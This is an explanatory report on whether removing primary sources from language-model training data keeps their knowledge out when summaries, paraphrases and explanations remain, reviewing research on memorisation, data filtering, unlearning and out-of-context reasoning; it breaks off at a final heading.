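# Removing primary sources from AI training data when other texts carry the same knowledge

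## Primary sources, derivative texts and what a model learns from them

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when its developer trains it to predict the next word across a large collection of documents, mostly from the web. Developers sometimes want to keep particular knowledge out. A publisher may object to the use of its books, or a company may not want its model to help anyone build a biological weapon. Before training starts, the developer can delete the documents in which the knowledge first appeared, or it can train the finished model to forget them. But other people have usually written about those documents, and their summaries, reviews and explanations carry some of the same facts.

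Suppose a developer deletes every complete copy of *Jane Eyre* from the training data but leaves the rest of the web alone. Encyclopedia entries still summarize the plot, study guides cover each chapter, reviews discuss Mr Rochester and the wife he keeps hidden upstairs, and quotation pages include "Reader, I married him." A model trained on what is left could very probably identify the owner of Thornfield Hall and explain why the first wedding fails, and it would probably get the famous line right. It could hardly recite an ordinary page from the middle of the book, and details that no reviewer mentions would be missing or wrong.

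Existing models provide only rough evidence about this case, because outsiders seldom know whether a given novel was in the training data. In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) had six models summarise well-known books without the text. The same models then graded the results against human-written summaries from the study-guide site SparkNotes, and most books averaged 6 to 7 points out of 10. Coronado-Blázquez notes that the training data includes summaries of such famous books even if it doesn't include the books themselves. The grades therefore don't show whether the models learned the content from the books or from the summaries.

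### Wording, facts and skills

Pretraining collections are too large for anyone to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained even fairly small research models on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training turns this text into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as lossy compression, meaning that only some of the information survives in the parameters. Much of the appeal of filtering is that a developer can find and delete a document in the training data before training, whereas nobody can do this in the parameters afterwards.

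A model may retain the wording of a text it was trained on. The ability to reproduce that wording is called verbatim memorisation, and it is distinct from knowing the facts in the text. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) test for it by giving a model the opening of a training document and checking whether its continuation matches the original exactly. The amount memorised varies widely between models. For *A Game of Thrones*, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports extraction rates from under 1% to almost 40%.

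Zucchet and colleagues define knowledge as information a model has stored "abstracted from the specific form in which it was encountered". A model knows that Paris is the capital of France if it can use that fact, rather than only complete one memorised sentence about Paris. To distinguish knowledge from memorisation, they trained models on invented biographies and scored them on phrasings that the models had not seen used for that person. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes reproducing training text from retaining the factual associations in it.

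A model can learn a text's wording without learning its facts equally well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues invented a set of events and wrote each one up as news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other ordinary web documents, and also as a structured outline of people, places and details. Models trained on the outlines soon fitted them almost perfectly, but improved less on multiple-choice questions about the events than models trained on the more varied web documents. The comparison is imperfect because the outlines were a much smaller set, so the models trained on them more often. In the *Jane Eyre* case, the reverse would happen, and a model would learn the plot well but memorize almost none of the prose.

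Knowing what a text teaches is different from being able to do it. Someone who reads three reviews of a piano-tuning manual may learn what the manual recommends and still be unable to tune a piano. Models show similar gaps even with simple facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning (further training on a small set of texts) on "A is B" did not teach a model that "B is A". A model can also keep a skill after the examples that taught it are removed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a developer who must remove a set of worked mathematical solutions from a model. The model might fail on every problem in the set and still be better at mathematics for having trained on the solutions. They call this remaining ability a derived capability, and argue that testers should look for it with new problems.

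### What derivative texts keep and lose

A primary source is the document in which someone first set out a piece of knowledge, such as a research paper, a book or a vendor's manual. A derivative text restates, summarises, quotes, reviews or explains what a primary source says. Whether a text is primary or derivative depends on the knowledge in question. A review of *Jane Eyre* is a derivative text for the novel's plot but a primary source for the reviewer's opinions.

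The term "derivative text" can be confused with related terms in librarianship and copyright law. Librarians arrange related works along a line from exact copies, through adaptations and digests, to criticism and commentary. In the cataloguing scheme that Tillett (2004) describes in *¿Qué es FRBR?*, "derivative" covers only the middle of that line, whereas a derivative text in this report can sit anywhere on it. Copyright law uses the term "derivative work". As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, US copyright protects original expression but not ideas or facts, so a text can pass on every fact in a book without infringing copyright.

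Derivative texts fall roughly into these types:

| Type | Example for a novel | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The full text on another website | Everything, including the wording | Often the name of the original publisher or site |
| Excerpt | A page of quotations | The exact wording of a few passages | The rest of the text, and usually the context |
| Paraphrase | A retelling in modern English | Most facts, and their order | The wording |
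| Summary | The plot section of an encyclopedia entry | Main events or findings | Minor details, and most of the evidence or method |
| Explanation | A study guide or a forum answer | The points that readers find hard, often with added background | Completeness, and sometimes accuracy |

A single page can mix primary and derivative text. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) traced passages from in-copyright novels to review sites and study guides, some of which included quotations in their chapter summaries.

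Developers now produce paraphrases in bulk. *RePro* (2025) describes a system that rewrites web pages for use in pretraining. Its instructions are to keep technical terms, factual details, reasoning and examples, and to add nothing new. If such a system works as intended, the paraphrase keeps nearly all of the page's knowledge, but a search for the original wording would not find the paraphrase.

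Summaries lose much more, and what they lose depends on who writes them. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared 5,400 machine-written summaries of 150 novels with the Wikipedia summaries of the same books and found only marginal overlap. One summary is therefore a poor substitute for a novel, though fifty by different people might together cover much of it.

The losses matter more for technical work than for fiction. A newspaper report on a laboratory study usually gives the finding but leaves out the quantities, settings and failed attempts that another laboratory would need to repeat the work. Textbooks and forum answers can restore some of these details, and even add steps that the original paper omitted because they seemed too obvious.

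### Filtering and unlearning

Provenance filtering removes training documents by where they come from, such as a publisher, a site or a collection. Bogen and colleagues give the example of training a new model without any data from a particular web domain. Pages on that domain then cannot have affected the model's parameters, but this guarantee does not cover pages on other domains that quote them.

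Content filtering removes training documents, or parts of them, based on their content, regardless of their source. O'Brien and colleagues searched documents for terms associated with hazardous biology and, in one version of their filter, passed the matches to a trained classifier for a second check. Such a filter can catch a forum post as easily as a journal article. Filter recall is the share of documents containing the target knowledge that the filter catches. If 10,000 documents contain a fact and recall is 99%, 100 of them stay in the training data. Recall is hard to measure because it requires a count of the documents the filter missed.

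Unlearning is further training or editing that aims to make a trained model lose particular knowledge. The developer specifies that knowledge with a forget set, a collection of texts or questions. Choosing the forget set is complicated because, as *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) points out, training data can encode a single piece of knowledge in different ways, and natural paragraphs bundle it with other facts worth keeping.

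Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for something stricter. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, here a precisely specified part of D. The standard of comparison is a model retrained from scratch on D∖F, meaning everything in D except F. Retraining involves chance, so the definition compares distributions of models:

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ_R is the retrained model, and L is the distribution of each. Dist is a chosen measure of distance, and τ is the largest distance that counts as success. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical.

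A model can meet this standard and still answer questions about F. Yoon and colleagues say that a retrained model may do so if duplicates, paraphrases or independent references remain in D∖F, and they count such answers as correct behaviour. Whether that is good enough depends on the reason for the removal. An author who objects to the use of her book might accept a model that learned the plot from reviews, but a developer who wants a model not to know a dangerous technique has failed if the model learned it from a tutorial. Much of the disagreement over whether removal "works" seems to come from people switching between these two aims.

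Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes away the influence of training data, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Most unlearning methods for generative models use suppression. Suppression could in principle cover knowledge from any source, including derivative texts, but the knowledge may remain in the model's parameters.

### Testing what a model still knows

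In a closed-book test, a model answers from what it learned in training, while in an open-book test it is also given a text containing the answer. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, tested two models both ways on 25 classics, asking for a detailed plot summary from either the title and author or the full text. The same models judged the summaries and on average rated those written from the full text more complete, although for *Ulysses* they mostly preferred the ones written from memory. Filtering is meant to reduce closed-book performance. A model trained without material on a subject can still use a text about it, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when given the relevant passage.

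Researchers cannot safely publish a test of dangerous facts, so they usually test proxy knowledge, which is harmless knowledge closely related to a hazardous subject. A low score is evidence that the model also lacks the dangerous knowledge only if the two kinds of knowledge tend to appear in the same documents, or if the same filter at least removes both.

A wrong answer is also weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. *The Future of Facts* found that recalling a fact and recognising it emerge at different points in training, so a model can have one ability without the other. In capability elicitation, evaluators try to bring out a model's best performance, for example by rewording the question, showing the model solved examples, intervening in its internal activity or training it a little further. With too little elicitation, a removal can look successful when the model has only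 stopped answering one form of question. Further training carries the opposite risk, since it may teach the model the knowledge evaluators meant to uncover. To address this, Yoon and colleagues give the same treatment to a reference model retrained without the data and compare the two. Even strong attempts have limits, and O'Brien and colleagues say their own attacks give only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour.

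### The claim as premises

The case against relying on the removal of primary sources can be set out as an argument:

1. Derivative texts in the training data contain the knowledge.
2. Models learn the knowledge from those texts.
3. The removal does not reach enough of those texts to prevent this.

If all of this is true of a piece of knowledge, a model will learn it whether or not the primary source is in the training data. Each premise can be true for one subject and false for another, and different evidence is relevant to each.

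Researchers can check whether derivative texts contain the knowledge by reading and searching them. Such texts plainly contain the plot of a famous novel, but it is much less clear whether they contain a laboratory technique. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific and engineering knowledge "arises only from a small subset of training documents", which would help explain why filtering worked for biology when other researchers had less success with toxic language. If they are right, there may be few derivative texts in such fields, and a good content filter could find most of them.

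Testing whether models learn from derivative texts requires training experiments, preferably with invented facts that a model cannot have seen anywhere else. Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran such an experiment, and their models got better at answering questions about invented events they had seen only in news stories, blog posts and similar texts. But scores also rose, slightly less, for invented events that the researchers had held out of training, so some of the gain must have come from learning the general style of the material. Tests of commercial models are weaker evidence. Chang and colleagues point out, for example, that nobody outside OpenAI can know what was in GPT-4's training data.

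Provenance filtering leaves alone everything outside the listed sources, so the premise about reach is close to true by construction. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse. Personal photographs showing the character stayed in the data, and the model can still generate a Mickey Mouse. Whether the premise holds for content filtering and unlearning is an open question. The best evidence comes from removing a fact's traces to different depths and training a model on each version of the data.

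In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English, continued its training on Persian web text, and deleted 500 facts from the Persian text in stages. Deleting every sentence that named both halves of a fact (Einstein and physics, for example) cut the Persian text by only 0.61% and left in some of the evidence for the facts. When they deleted every sentence that mentioned a fact's subject, such as Einstein, and tested the model with wrong answers that were hard to rule out by association, most of the facts it had learned in English did not carry over into Persian. The models were small and the facts were simple, but a filter that removed only explicit statements of a fact would have left in some of the text the model learned it from.

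## Experiments on how restatements teach a model a fact

Most texts that remain after a primary source is removed restate its content. A model usually learns a fact better from several differently worded texts than from one text repeated. In training, a model learns to predict each word from the words before it. If it reads the same text hundreds of times, it can use any of those earlier words as a cue, and so complete the sentence without connecting the fact to the person or thing it concerns. If the wording and order change from text to text, most of those cues no longer predict the next word, and the subject itself becomes the most reliable cue.

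### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with 100,000 invented people. Each person's biography had one sentence each on their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They trained small models, mostly of 124 million parameters, only on these biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning taught the models what the questions looked like, but they could only have learned the answers about the second half from the biographies.

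A model trained on one biography per person could fill in the six facts almost perfectly as it went through the biography, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each reworded and with its sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6%. Rewording alone gave 41%, and shuffling the same sentences five ways without rewording gave 70%. In all four cases, the model had roughly 540 readings per person, or about 108 of each version when there were five biographies. Even a model more than five times as large still failed after 1,350 readings of single biographies.

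To find out how the models stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from a model's internal activity at different points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier did little better than chance at identifying the employer until just before the employer's name appeared, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. They infer that the model had tied the employer to the preceding details, such as the birthday and university, which are missing from a question that gives only the person's name. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared. The same explanation fits the birth-date results. The model trained on single biographies, where the birth date always came straight after the name, answered 33% of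 birth-date questions correctly but did badly on questions about the other facts.

A model can learn a fact even if only one text stating it survives. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with one biography each. In another experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the texts about them had not changed. Ordinary books and encyclopedia articles did not have this effect. The variety can apparently come from similar texts about other people, which all remain when a developer deletes restatements of one fact.

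*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports a test of 300 facts that appeared in training only as plain statements. The model produced none of them when asked for them in a list format. When 5% of the facts in training, all different from the tested ones, appeared in list and other request formats, the model produced 38% of the tested facts. At 20%, it produced 74%. Adding more paraphrased statements of that same 5% of facts had almost no effect (0.3%). Web text is full of lists, quizzes and answered questions, so a model trained on it has probably learned most of these formats.

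Larger pretrained models show a milder form of the problem. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that trained on one repeated statement often gave approximately correct answers, but scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. They also did worse than models trained on varied examples when a question required them to apply the fact or combine it with another.

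### Rewriting real documents

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used 265 real articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Their system, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in a text and then write passages about how pairs and trios of them are related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for every token of the source. The researchers continued training Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on this text and then gave it four-choice questions about the original documents.

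Closed-book accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%. The original Llama model scored 60.35% when a search system gave it relevant passages, so training on the generated texts produced about 80% of the gain that came from having the documents at hand. Training on the documents themselves left the model slightly worse than before. Plain rephrasing also did much worse than EntiGraph. Yang and colleagues stopped generating rephrasings at 38 million tokens, so the final corpora were very different in size, but the gap was already clear by that point.

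EntiGraph adds no facts to the source, so the improvement needs explaining. Yang and colleagues offer a simplified model in which a document is a set of links between things. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a model that only memorises will learn both links but not the one from A to C. A generated passage about A and C supplies it. After t rounds of writing, the share of links the model knows is approximately

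Acc(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

where p is the share of links stated in the source, and C sets how much further the total can rise. Some links take longer to appear than others: μ(k) is the share of links of type k, and aₖ is the chance that one round adds a given link of that type. Accuracy grows quickly at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off, because links that do not follow from the source never appear. The curve fits the measured scores well. Human writers are under no such limit, since a teacher or reviewer can add knowledge from elsewhere.

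Rephrasing also helps in much larger models. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a test on an early version of Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, scored on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original wiki text gave 23.76%, ten passes over one rephrased version gave 27.39%, and a single pass over ten different rephrasings gave 28.94%. The gain of about five points is small compared with the result for invented biographies, perhaps because many of these facts already appeared elsewhere in the model's training data. Moonshot still adopted rephrasing, though it rephrased each collection at most twice.

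In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had models devise their own ways of studying a document and write the study texts. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these texts scored 66% on SimpleQA questions drawn from Wikipedia, compared with about 16% after ordinary fine-tuning on the documents. They also trained a model of that size on a trillion generated tokens, and it beat models with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions. In *SPA* (2026), a model trained on five generated texts for each of 200 short passages answered 58.2% of questions about the passages. *SPA* judges five texts per passage insufficient, and 27 did better.

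In all of these experiments, the model writing the new texts was given the source. The Kimi Team also compared each rewritten passage with the original to check that it kept the same meaning. Much writing on the web is less careful. For example, a forum post may rely on someone's memory of a news story about a paper.

### Training without the source

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing what happens when the source is missing, in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*. They collected 36 recent documents that their models could not have seen: twelve computer science papers, twelve opinions from US appeals courts and twelve medical case reports. They had a language model write a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page about each document. They then added different mixtures of these texts to the training data of OLMo-2, a family of open models,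 keeping the total number of relevant tokens equal.

They ran one version of the experiment under conditions close to ordinary pretraining, with a 7-billion-parameter model. It gave these scores on multiple-choice questions:

| Added training text | Facts stated in the source | Conclusions that follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Source, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Source and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
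| Source, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model that never saw the sources did best on both kinds of question. When it had to complete sentences based closely on the source's wording, it did worse than the other models with added text, but still much better than the model with none. The explanations contained the exact target phrases less often than the sources did, so they had not simply given away the answers. This is good evidence that derivative texts can teach a model what a primary source says. But the improvement on stated facts was only eight points, and it took a lot of explanations, which appeared in every one of 100 consecutive training steps.

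A model with one billion parameters gained little from explanations, but the benefit grew with model size up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size Lee and colleagues tried. If the trend continues, today's much larger commercial models would gain more from explanations than the models in these experiments did. The quality of the writer mattered surprisingly little. Explanations from eleven model set-ups all produced similar results, although set-ups that wrote more text tended to teach better. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern with human-written web pages, but they call this result suggestive because the pages covered only two of the documents.

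Their results also help with a disagreement over paraphrases. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into the training of an earlier OLMo model ten times, 100 steps apart. Each encounter made the correct words more likely, but the effect then faded. Identical copies had a larger effect than paraphrases, but it faded faster, and the two ended up about equal. This seems hard to reconcile with the large advantage of varied biographies.

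Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each parameter update. Allen-Zhu and Li used 96, and Chang, Park and colleagues used 2,048. In a small batch, a repeated text strongly influences each update, and the model overfits to its wording. When Lee and colleagues used a batch of 64, repeating the source stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then did harm, whereas paraphrases kept helping until about 40. In a large batch, the other text prevents much of this overfitting, so paraphrases have less advantage over repetition. Commercial pretraining uses large batches, so a reworded copy of a deleted document may teach a commercial model about as much as the original would have, and a good explanation may teach it more.

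### How many documents a fact needs

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did the best-known early work on how the number of restatements affects learning, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on those with 10,000. People who were given the relevant text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions were not simply harder.

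Kandpal and colleagues also tested the relationship between document count and accuracy by retraining a model. They sampled questions across the full range of matching-document counts, deleted all the matching documents (about 30% of the dataset) and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many matching documents but barely changed on those that had had few, because the original model mostly got them wrong too. The experiment shows that deletion works if it reaches every document that links the subject to the answer, but that it can also remove a lot of harmless text.

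Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Later work complicates this estimate. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references, and found that recall follows an S-shaped curve as model size and topic frequency increase. Recall stays at a minimum for very rare topics, where models make references up, then rises roughly with the logarithm of frequency until it nears its maximum for very common topics. Larger models mainly extend recall to rarer topics.

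Rare facts are also more likely than popular ones to be stored but not recalled. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), larger models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but had much more trouble recalling the rare ones. In small models, the gap in storage was also large. An ordinary test of a large model may therefore overstate how well a filter worked if a few documents about the fact remain.

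*LMEnt* (2025), which tracks mentions of people and things more accurately than a search for names can, found that equally frequent facts could differ in how well a model learned and kept them, partly depending on when they appeared in training. Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that forgetting creates a "learnability threshold": if the gap between two encounters with a fact is too long, the effect of the first disappears before the second, and the model never learns the fact however long training lasts.

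### Counting what a filter leaves

A harmless example shows how the different kinds of removal compare. Suppose a survey report states the number of puffins nesting on a small island, and 60 other pages repeat the number: 20 news stories, 10 reference pages and 30 forum posts. The expected number of remaining exposures is

E = Σᵢ nᵢ(1 − rᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of documents of type i that contain the fact, and rᵢ is the share of them that the developer removes. For a content filter, rᵢ is its recall on that type. Deleting only the report leaves 60 exposures. Deleting a random half of all the documents, much as OpenAI halved its biology data for one model, leaves 61 × 0.5, or about 30. A content filter with 95% recall on every type leaves 61 × 0.05, or about 3.

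*NanoKnow* (2026) checks whether documents contain the answer to a question, and groups questions by the number of such documents in the training data of nanochat, a small open model. Closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high in the group with the most such documents as in the group with the fewest. Kandpal and colleagues' counts need adjusting, because only about a third of the documents they sampled held enough information to answer the question. Sixty documents that state a fact would therefore correspond to roughly 180 on their scale.

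| Removal | Exposures left | Group in *NanoKnow* | Approximate count on Kandpal and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report only | 60 | 51 or more | 180 |
| Half of everything | about 30 | 21–50 | 90 |
| Content filter, 95% recall | about 3 | 1–5 | 9 |

Deleting the report alone should make almost no difference to whether a model learns the number. Halving the number of documents that state it probably does little more. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points over a thousandfold increase in documents, an average of 3 points per doubling. The 95% filter is equivalent to a little more than four halvings. It moves the fact from the top group in *NanoKnow* to the bottom one, but some documents remain, and BLOOM still answered a quarter of the questions that had around ten relevant documents. Some of those answers may have been lucky or educated guesses.

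The controlled experiments seem to give similar results, but their exposure counts are harder to apply to commercial models. Three exposures is fewer than the ten that Chang, Park and colleagues used and far fewer than the 540 readings of each invented person. Sixty is more than the 20 or so at which repeating a source stopped helping in the small-batch test. But Chang, Park and colleagues presented each passage about once every 420 million tokens. If 60 pages about puffins were spread evenly through the 15.5 trillion tokens used for Kimi K2, one would appear about every 260 billion tokens, some 600 times less often. The controlled experiments are therefore better evidence about which texts teach well than about how many a commercial model needs. A developer who trains on the same data several times must also multiply E by the number of passes.

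Filters rarely have the same recall on every type of text. Suppose this one catches 99% of the report, news stories and reference pages but only 80% of the forum posts. The expected number of texts left is 31 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.2, or about 6, nearly all of them forum posts. An average recall figure would not show this difference. It matters because question-and-answer pages were among the texts that taught well in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

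The expected number of missed documents is also only an average. With 95% recall and independent misses, the filter has a 4% chance of removing all 61 documents. Recall would have to exceed 98.4% to bring the expected number below one. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because people copy from each other, and a filter that misses one wording will tend to miss its copies.

Finally, each detail needs its own count of the texts that state it. The invented biographies and their rewrites kept all six facts, and Allen-Zhu and Li discarded any machine-written version that left one out. News stories about the puffins would repeat the total, but perhaps only two of the 60 pages would explain how the surveyors counted birds hidden in burrows. Deleting the report would then remove one of just three texts that describe the method, and a filter with 95% recall would remove all three about 86%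 of the time. The formula ignores pages that don't state a fact but would let a model work it out.

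## Experiments on facts that no training text states

Even if a developer removes a primary source and every restatement of it, the remaining texts may contain enough evidence for a model to work out what it said. This is easy to confuse with an ordinary filtering failure. Suppose a developer tries to delete every statement that a village library closes on Wednesdays. A model could still learn the closing day by any of three routes:

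- **A missed restatement.** A page about a choir mentions that the singers rehearse in the library on Wednesdays, when it is closed. The filter overlooks the page because it is about music.
- **A deduction from general knowledge.** One page says that libraries in the county close on their local market day. Another says that the village holds its market on Wednesdays.
- **A pattern across many documents.** Hundreds of posts mention borrowing books there on particular dates, and none of the dates is a Wednesday.

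A better filter would catch the page about the choir. The developer would have to delete either the county's rule or the market day to prevent the deduction, but both are useful to other people. The pattern is even harder to remove, because no single post reveals the closing day.

If a filtered model shows knowledge that the filter should have removed, the first possibility to rule out is that the filter missed a restatement. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed absent from their training data. It also cites data-cleaning work that found unwanted text inside otherwise harmless documents, which is one plausible explanation. The most informative experiments therefore use invented facts or hide real ones behind codes.

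Deductions and patterns both involve out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines this as reaching a conclusion through non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the model's context window, the text it is currently processing. For example, a model might immediately name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born. It probably never read a sentence connecting the two, so it presumably combined her birth year with that year's winner internally.

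### Connecting the Dots

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer a pattern from many documents. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that depended on a hidden fact but never stated it. They then asked questions in a different form, which a model could answer reliably only if it had learned the fact. The prompts included none of the training examples, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

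In the best-known task, the hidden facts were the identities of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each city had a code, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The model trained on 5,045 examples per city, most of them giving its distance or compass direction from a known city. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't simply name a nearby city. Treutlein and colleagues added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances, to prevent exact matches with figures memorised in pretraining.

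Ten fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models, when asked which city a code stood for, named the right one 56% of the time. This is an average over five cities, so it does not show how often they identified Paris. The models could also use what they had learned. Given five dishes, one from the hidden city's country and four from nearby countries, they put 57% probability on the right dish.

A model might often say "Paris" because Paris is famous, so Treutlein and colleagues measured, as a baseline, how often the models gave each city's name across questions about all the codes. With five cities, this baseline averages at most 20%. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the fine-tuned models with the original model.

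They also gave the original GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, again without allowing written reasoning, and it did no better than the baseline. The fine-tuned models therefore probably learned the city's identity during training, rather than recalling their training examples and working it out when asked. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment that trained only a model's representations of new words on simple logical relations such as symmetry. The model's inferences were mostly better than chance, but not consistent from one question to the next.

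The five tasks in *Connecting the Dots* gave mixed results:

| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from a coded city | Which city it is | Right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Often got the direction of the bias, but couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones |
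| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a named function | The rule, such as x + 14 | Correct definitions for most of the simple rules, but trouble with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two functions with no names | Which two of five functions produced them | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% probability on the right value, against 50% for guessing |

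Small changes to a task could strongly affect whether the models learned it. They defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of learning x + 5, although in a separate run they learned x + 883. Existing knowledge could also lead to wrong answers. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues chose large, famous cities to avoid this problem, so the 56% comes from favourable cases. If someone removes an obscure fact, the model might infer a more famous one instead.

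The coin results show that an ordinary question can miss something a model has learned. When asked whether a coin landed on its favoured side 70% or 80% of the time, every model gave 80% the higher probability, even those trained on a 70% coin. But the models trained on an 80% coin gave that answer a higher probability than the others did. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell which coin a GPT-3.5 model had been trained on by comparing these probabilities.

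GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, though the two models may differ in more than size. Meta's Llama 3 also beat the baseline on parity, but its 70-billion-parameter version was not consistently better than the 8-billion one. Later work extended the result to models' own behaviour. Evans describes a model that learned to make risky financial choices from data that never mentioned risk, and then called itself "risk-loving". *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) notes that models report such behaviour only in some circumstances.

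The task was much easier in fine-tuning than it would be in pretraining on a web-scale collection. One in five training examples in the city task was about the same hidden city, whereas the posts about the library would be scattered among billions of unrelated pages. Treutlein and colleagues expect that irrelevant documents could make such inferences harder in pretraining, but they think more varied data might help.

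### Combining separate facts

A model needs far fewer documents to deduce a fact than to infer it from a pattern, because it can combine two facts that it learned from ordinary statements. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as whom Russ married and where that person was born. The models learned the individual facts, and they could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

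Models could still answer immediately if the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or if they had learned one of them in pretraining. For instance, a model that had just learned that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether small language models could combine facts learned in pretraining. They gave each person in Allen-Zhu and Li's 100,000 invented biographies a friend and an enemy, and trained models on the extended biographies from scratch. After fine-tuning on questions, the models correctly answered about 97% of single-fact questions, but only about 1% of two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added pretraining texts that combined facts about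 some of the people. Two-step accuracy rose to as much as 76% on new questions about those people, but stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must have seen a person in such combined contexts before it can make this kind of deduction internally. They expect this to hold at any scale, but their largest model had only 774 million parameters. They leave open whether related facts that occur together in ordinary long documents could have the same effect.

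Larger models trained on real text do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini's score is a little uncertain because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning. He marked any answer returned with reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have gone unreported.

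A model might also answer a two-step question from memory if it has seen the subject and the answer together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Greenblatt instead combined facts that people have little reason to mention together, so memorisation seems unlikely to explain most of Gemini's correct answers.

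The experiments barred models from writing out their reasoning, but most people who use a model allow it. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine even newly learned facts when they wrote out their steps. A developer who deletes a conclusion but leaves two simple premises in the data should therefore expect a capable model to reach the conclusion when someone asks the right question. The same problem arises in unlearning.

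### Could a model rederive a technical procedure?

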